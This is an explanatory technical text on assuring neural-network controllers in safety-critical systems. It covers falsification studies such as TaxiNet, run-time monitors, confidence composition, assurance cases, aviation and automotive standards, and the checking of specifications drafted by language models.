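Rerunning the verifier would not reveal a missing delay, because the network satisfies ψ throughout. A typical sign of one is that the real robot swings from side to side when the simulated robot does not. Engineers can check for one by measuring the longest time from sensor sample to physical response on the finished robot, under full computing load, and comparing it with the time in the model.

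### Changes after the proof

Checking a hash of the network file detects retraining but not changes to the code around the network. For example, if an update widens the range of the car's sensor software from ±4 m to ±5 m, the scaling becomes z = (x + 5)/10, and a network that used to give the ideal output now gives only 80% of it. The hash still matches, but at readings of 3.25 and −3.25 m, c + 2x₀ − x₁ is 1.95, which exceeds the limit of 1.25.

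The team should therefore record a version for everything that appears in either proof, including the scaling code, the sensor model and the brakes. The National Academies list documenting all changes, including maintenance, as part of a functional safety assessment. The simplest check for a reviewer is to pick a recent change, such as a new brake supplier, and ask which assumption it affects and who confirmed that the assumption still holds.

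### Hazards outside the formula

Analyzing the proofs cannot reveal that the requirement concerns the wrong danger. The warehouse requirement protects stationary pallets in front of the robot, but a robot that satisfies it could still reverse into a person or brake so hard that its load falls off. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as a notable example of an accident involving inadequate safety requirements.

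Reviewers can start from the hazard list and find the formula that covers each entry. They can also generate runs that satisfy the formula, show them to people who know the site, and ask whether any of the runs would count as an accident. Reviewers should also check the formula's numerical limits against the hazard. Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed the TaxiNet taxiing system against a limit of 8 m from the centre line, whereas another study of TaxiNet used 1.5 m, and a proof for 8 m would not establish the stricter requirement.

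### Falsification as a test of the link

Falsification, the search for a run that violates the requirement, can test all these connections together. If both proofs are correct and every assumption holds in the simulator, no simulated run can violate the requirement. A violating run therefore shows that a proof is wrong or an assumption fails, and the team can find out which by checking the run step by step.

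| What the violating run contains | Where to look |
|---|---|
| A starting state, disturbance or sensor error outside the assumed range | The assumption, or a simulator that allows too much |
| A movement that the plant model does not permit | The plant model, including its delays |
| A network output that violates ψ | The input range, the scaling or the version of the network |
| None of these | The formula, the software model or one of the proof tools |

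The search should use the complete robot software and, if possible, a simulator that another team built, because a simulator that uses the proof's equations will also contain any mistakes in them.

If the search finds nothing, the reviewer needs to know how well it can detect faults. The team could test this by planting one, for example by letting the crosswind car's network deviate from the ideal output by 1.6 m instead of 1.25 m. This can take the car 0.35 m off the road, but only when the network's error, both sensor errors and the gust all reach their limits in the same direction. Random simulation would probably miss this case. If a search misses the planted fault, its failure to find others is only weak evidence that none exist.

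### Searching for the errors that matter

Falsification is difficult with a camera, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, made the search manageable by first asking where the network's errors could affect the outcome. Their method has four steps:

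1. Replace the network with one that is always right, and use simulation to find the starting conditions from which the system is safe.
2. Do the same with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search for images in that region that the real network misclassifies, and simulate the whole system with them.

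The researchers tested an emergency-braking system with starting speeds of up to 40 mph and a stationary car up to 60 m ahead. A radar covers the last 30 m, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier. The search varied only three properties of the image: the stationary car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. With the AlexNet classifier, misclassifications at 25 mph and 40 m and at 31 mph and 56 m led to collisions, but one at 25 mph and 45 m was harmless. In one of the failing cases, the researchers moved the stationary car sideways to a place where the classifier recognised it, and the braking system avoided the collision by about 9 m.

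A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an isolated error at a distance of about 5 m. This would count as a failure in a test of the network alone, but it did not affect the braking system because the radar covers that range.

The first two steps are useful to a reviewer even without the image search. If the first step shows that the system is unsafe with a perfect network, no specification for the network can make the system proof succeed. The second step is less conclusive because a network that is always wrong is not necessarily the worst one. In braking, each missed image only delays the response, so an always-wrong network is a reasonable stand-in for the worst case. In steering, a mixture of right and wrong answers could be more dangerous than a constant error, so the region of uncertainty might leave out unsafe conditions.

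### Redesigning the taxiing system

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied falsification to an early version of Boeing's TaxiNet. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and measures how close each run comes to violating the requirement. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

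Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. In many tests, the aircraft started up to 8 m from the line and up to 30 degrees off course. The researchers therefore required it to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds of these tests and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The scenarios also varied the distance along the runway, the time of day, the clouds and the rain.

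In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway in 9% of runs. Plotting the results against each condition showed that it performed poorly in the early morning and failed completely about 1,400 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. On clear afternoons the results were erratic. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon, so they repeated the runs with shadows switched off, and the erratic behaviour disappeared.

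They then replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and reran the failing cases. Every run met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering controller. This test is the empirical counterpart of checking that the system proof works with an ideal ψ.

Finally, they retrained the network on new sets of simulated images, each the same size as the original set.

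| Training images | Requirement met | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing but worse than the two before it along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had scored 82%, adding images of the crossing, and its score fell to 73%. Retraining on counterexamples can therefore introduce new failures, so the whole search has to be repeated afterwards. Fremont and colleagues describe TaxiNet as a prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and call a failure rate of 14% clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

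These tests found failures easily because failures were common. Finding rare failures requires a guided search, which can only explore conditions that somebody has thought to vary. Newer tools take their scenarios from documents instead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes two for self-driving cars. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic rules into structured scenarios, and SAFE reconstructs crashes from the text and road sketches in accident reports. SAFE may help find overlooked hazards, since it starts from real accidents.

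### What a monitor can observe, and when

Some assumptions can fail only after the robot enters service. A run-time monitor checks for such failures so the robot can switch to a simpler, verified controller or stop. The monitors described in an earlier section check the network's estimates against the weakest assumption. Monitors can also check assumptions about the plant and the environment, if violations show up in the sensor data early enough for the robot to respond.

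| Warehouse assumption | How the robot could check it | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 m from the pallet at the start | Read the estimate when the operator selects autonomous mode | Before it matters |
| Estimate within 0.5 m | Compare it with a laser rangefinder | At every image |
| Brakes act within 0.1 s | Time the response to a brake command | Only during braking |
| Deceleration of at least 2 m/s² | Measure the change of speed | Only during braking |

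The last two results may come too late. In the worst case, the pallet is 1.5 m away when the brakes begin to act. On a wet floor that allows only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the robot hits the pallet at 1 m/s even if the monitor detects the problem at once. A short brake test at the entrance to each aisle would provide the same information early enough to act on it.

Engineers often average a monitor's signal to avoid false alarms, which adds delay. If the comparison with the rangefinder takes ten images, the robot travels 2 m before the alarm. To remain safe during that time, it would have to brake when the estimated distance is 4.4 m instead of 2.4 m.

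Sometimes an assumption is violated in the same step as the accident. The crosswind car's invariant allows p + v + w to be almost 2 m, so a wind shift of 1.5 m/s, above the assumed limit of 1 m/s, can put the car almost 3.5 m from the centre before any monitor reacts. An alarm set at 0.8 m/s gives some warning only if the wind shifts grow gradually.

Zheng and colleagues add that some properties are impossible to monitor because they depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to compute. Monitors also make mistakes. The National Academies point out that a detector meant to tell whether a car is within its permitted operating conditions may itself rely on a learned vision system, whose errors can threaten safety.

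Even so, run-time monitors have been useful on hardware. In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, they detected faults that engineers had injected into the grasping robot.

### Combining several monitors

A proof usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor often gives only a probability that one of them holds. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine these probabilities, according to the logic of the proof, into one estimate of whether the guarantee still applies. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions about its starting state, dynamics and sensors. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded data, so that when it reports 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.

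If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply their confidences, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This rule treats the assumptions as independent, which Ruchkin and colleagues call conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when a proof needs both assumptions, a shared cause makes multiplication more conservative. If each assumption holds 90% of the time and both fail in the same weather, they hold together 90% of the time, while multiplying gives 81%. Assuming independence can give too high a confidence when only one of two redundant sensors has to work. If each sensor works 90% of the time, independence gives 99%, but the correct figure is 90% if the same rain disables both.

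The researchers tested several rules on a simulated mountain car and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table gives the average gap between the stated confidence and how often runs were safe.

| | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.19 |
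| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian update | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors with the product or logistic regression clearly helped on the mountain car. On the underwater vehicle, the product was no better than the first monitor alone. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs data recorded from all the monitors together, whereas the product lets teams develop each monitor separately.

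For safety, overconfidence matters more than the average gap. In the worst of the ten confidence bands, the product overstated the chance of a safe run by about 0.18 on both systems. With a reading of 0.9, the true chance could be about 0.72, and the threshold for switching to the backup controller should allow for this.

The method also exposes unrealistic assumptions. If engineers verify a system only for a perfect sensor, a monitor that checks this assumption will raise the alarm almost constantly. Such frequent alarms in ordinary conditions are a sign that the proof covers too little of the robot's real operation.

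### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which every claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this practice. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, as in the underwater-vehicle project that Farrell and colleagues describe.

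A compositional proof fits this structure well, because it already separates the main claim from the claims that support it. For the crosswind car, the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car never leaves the road if all the claims below are true | System proof in Rocq | A hazard that "on the road" does not cover |
| The network satisfies ψ | Marabou's result, with a certificate | An empty or wrongly scaled input range |
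| The car runs the verified network and scaling | File hashes and comparison of outputs | An update that nobody recorded |
| Sensor error is at most 0.25 m | Bench tests at the extremes of temperature and vibration | A sensor that drifts with age |
| The wind changes by at most 1 m/s each second | Weather records for the route and a monitor | A bridge or tunnel exit with stronger gusts |
| Each output takes effect before the next movement | Delay measured on the finished car | A slower processor |

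The first two rows contain the mathematics, but the others are more likely to fail in service and rest on a different kind of evidence. Zheng and colleagues argue that proofs, test statistics and field records should not be merged into a single confidence score, because each remains valid under different conditions. For example, if the weather records come from another valley, they don't support the wind claim, but the two proofs are still correct.

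Zheng and colleagues also propose continuous assurance cases, which operators update with evidence from deployment. When a component changes, the team would redo only the claims that depend on it. This requires each claim to list its dependencies precisely. Zheng and colleagues consider the rules for updating such a case an open research problem.

### What standards ask for

Existing standards call for tracing requirements to components, but they were mostly written for conventional software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, calls for tracing in both directions between requirements and code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that such tracing fails for learned components, because the requirements determine neither the training process nor the resulting weights.

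 The same paper, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), cites earlier aviation research that describes the link between requirement and implementation as statistical.

For a controller network, a compositional proof can supply much of the missing trace. The system proof connects the aircraft's requirement to ψ, and the network proof connects ψ to the trained weights. Individual weights have no requirements, so an authority would have to accept ψ as the lowest level of the trace. For most perception networks, the connection between ψ and the weights remains statistical.

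A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing an aviation standard for this situation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the standard describes a W-shaped process in which engineers first design and validate the learned model, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware. It relies heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254, and the industry expects regulators to accept it as a way of showing compliance. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when EUROCAE's website gave a target publication date of 31 December.

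ISO/PAS 8800 has covered the safety of AI components in road vehicles since December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard.

SACE and AMLAS, the two frameworks that Shahbeigi and Hawkins examined, apply across industries. The fourth of SACE's eight stages passes safety requirements down through the levels of a design. AMLAS then covers the learned component in six stages, each of which produces evidence for the safety case. Neither framework prescribes a method for showing that the lower-level requirements are adequate, so a team can use a system proof.

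### Specifications drafted by foundation models

Writing specifications is slow, and much of the source material is in ordinary language, such as regulations, manuals and incident reports. In their agenda of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues propose using foundation models, such as large language models, to draft requirements, contracts and monitoring rules from these documents. The agenda grew out of a research seminar and includes no experiment of its own measuring how often such drafts are right.

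They insist that every draft is only a candidate. A generated formula can be grammatically correct and still misrepresent its source, leave out an exception or add an assumption that the physical system does not support. Suppose a model translates "in autonomous mode, the robot shall stay at least 0.5 m from any pallet" as

G((autonomous and pallet detected) → distance ≥ 0.5).

The added condition requires the robot to avoid only pallets it has detected, so a perception network that never detects anything satisfies the requirement, even if the robot drives into pallets. The condition looks sensible because a robot can't avoid a pallet it has not detected. The formula also passes syntax and type checks and doesn't contradict itself, so a system proof based on it could be correct even though the robot is unsafe.

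In the proposed workflow, the foundation model writes a draft, an independent tool checks it, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt. The checks cover syntax, types, consistency, agreement with recorded behaviour and a trace to the original document. For proofs and translated code, this can remove the need to trust the foundation model, because a small checker can confirm the result. A checker cannot fully confirm a specification, because no tool can determine what the English sentence was meant to say.

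Example runs can bring that meaning into the check. Before seeing the draft, people who know the warehouse label a set of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, including one in which the robot hits a pallet it never detected. The draft above would accept that run and so fail the test. The team can also obtain two drafts independently and use a solver to find a run that satisfies one and violates the other. If the second draft lacks the "pallet detected" condition, the solver will return a run in which the robot hits an undetected pallet, and a warehouse manager who can't read temporal logic can say which draft is wrong.
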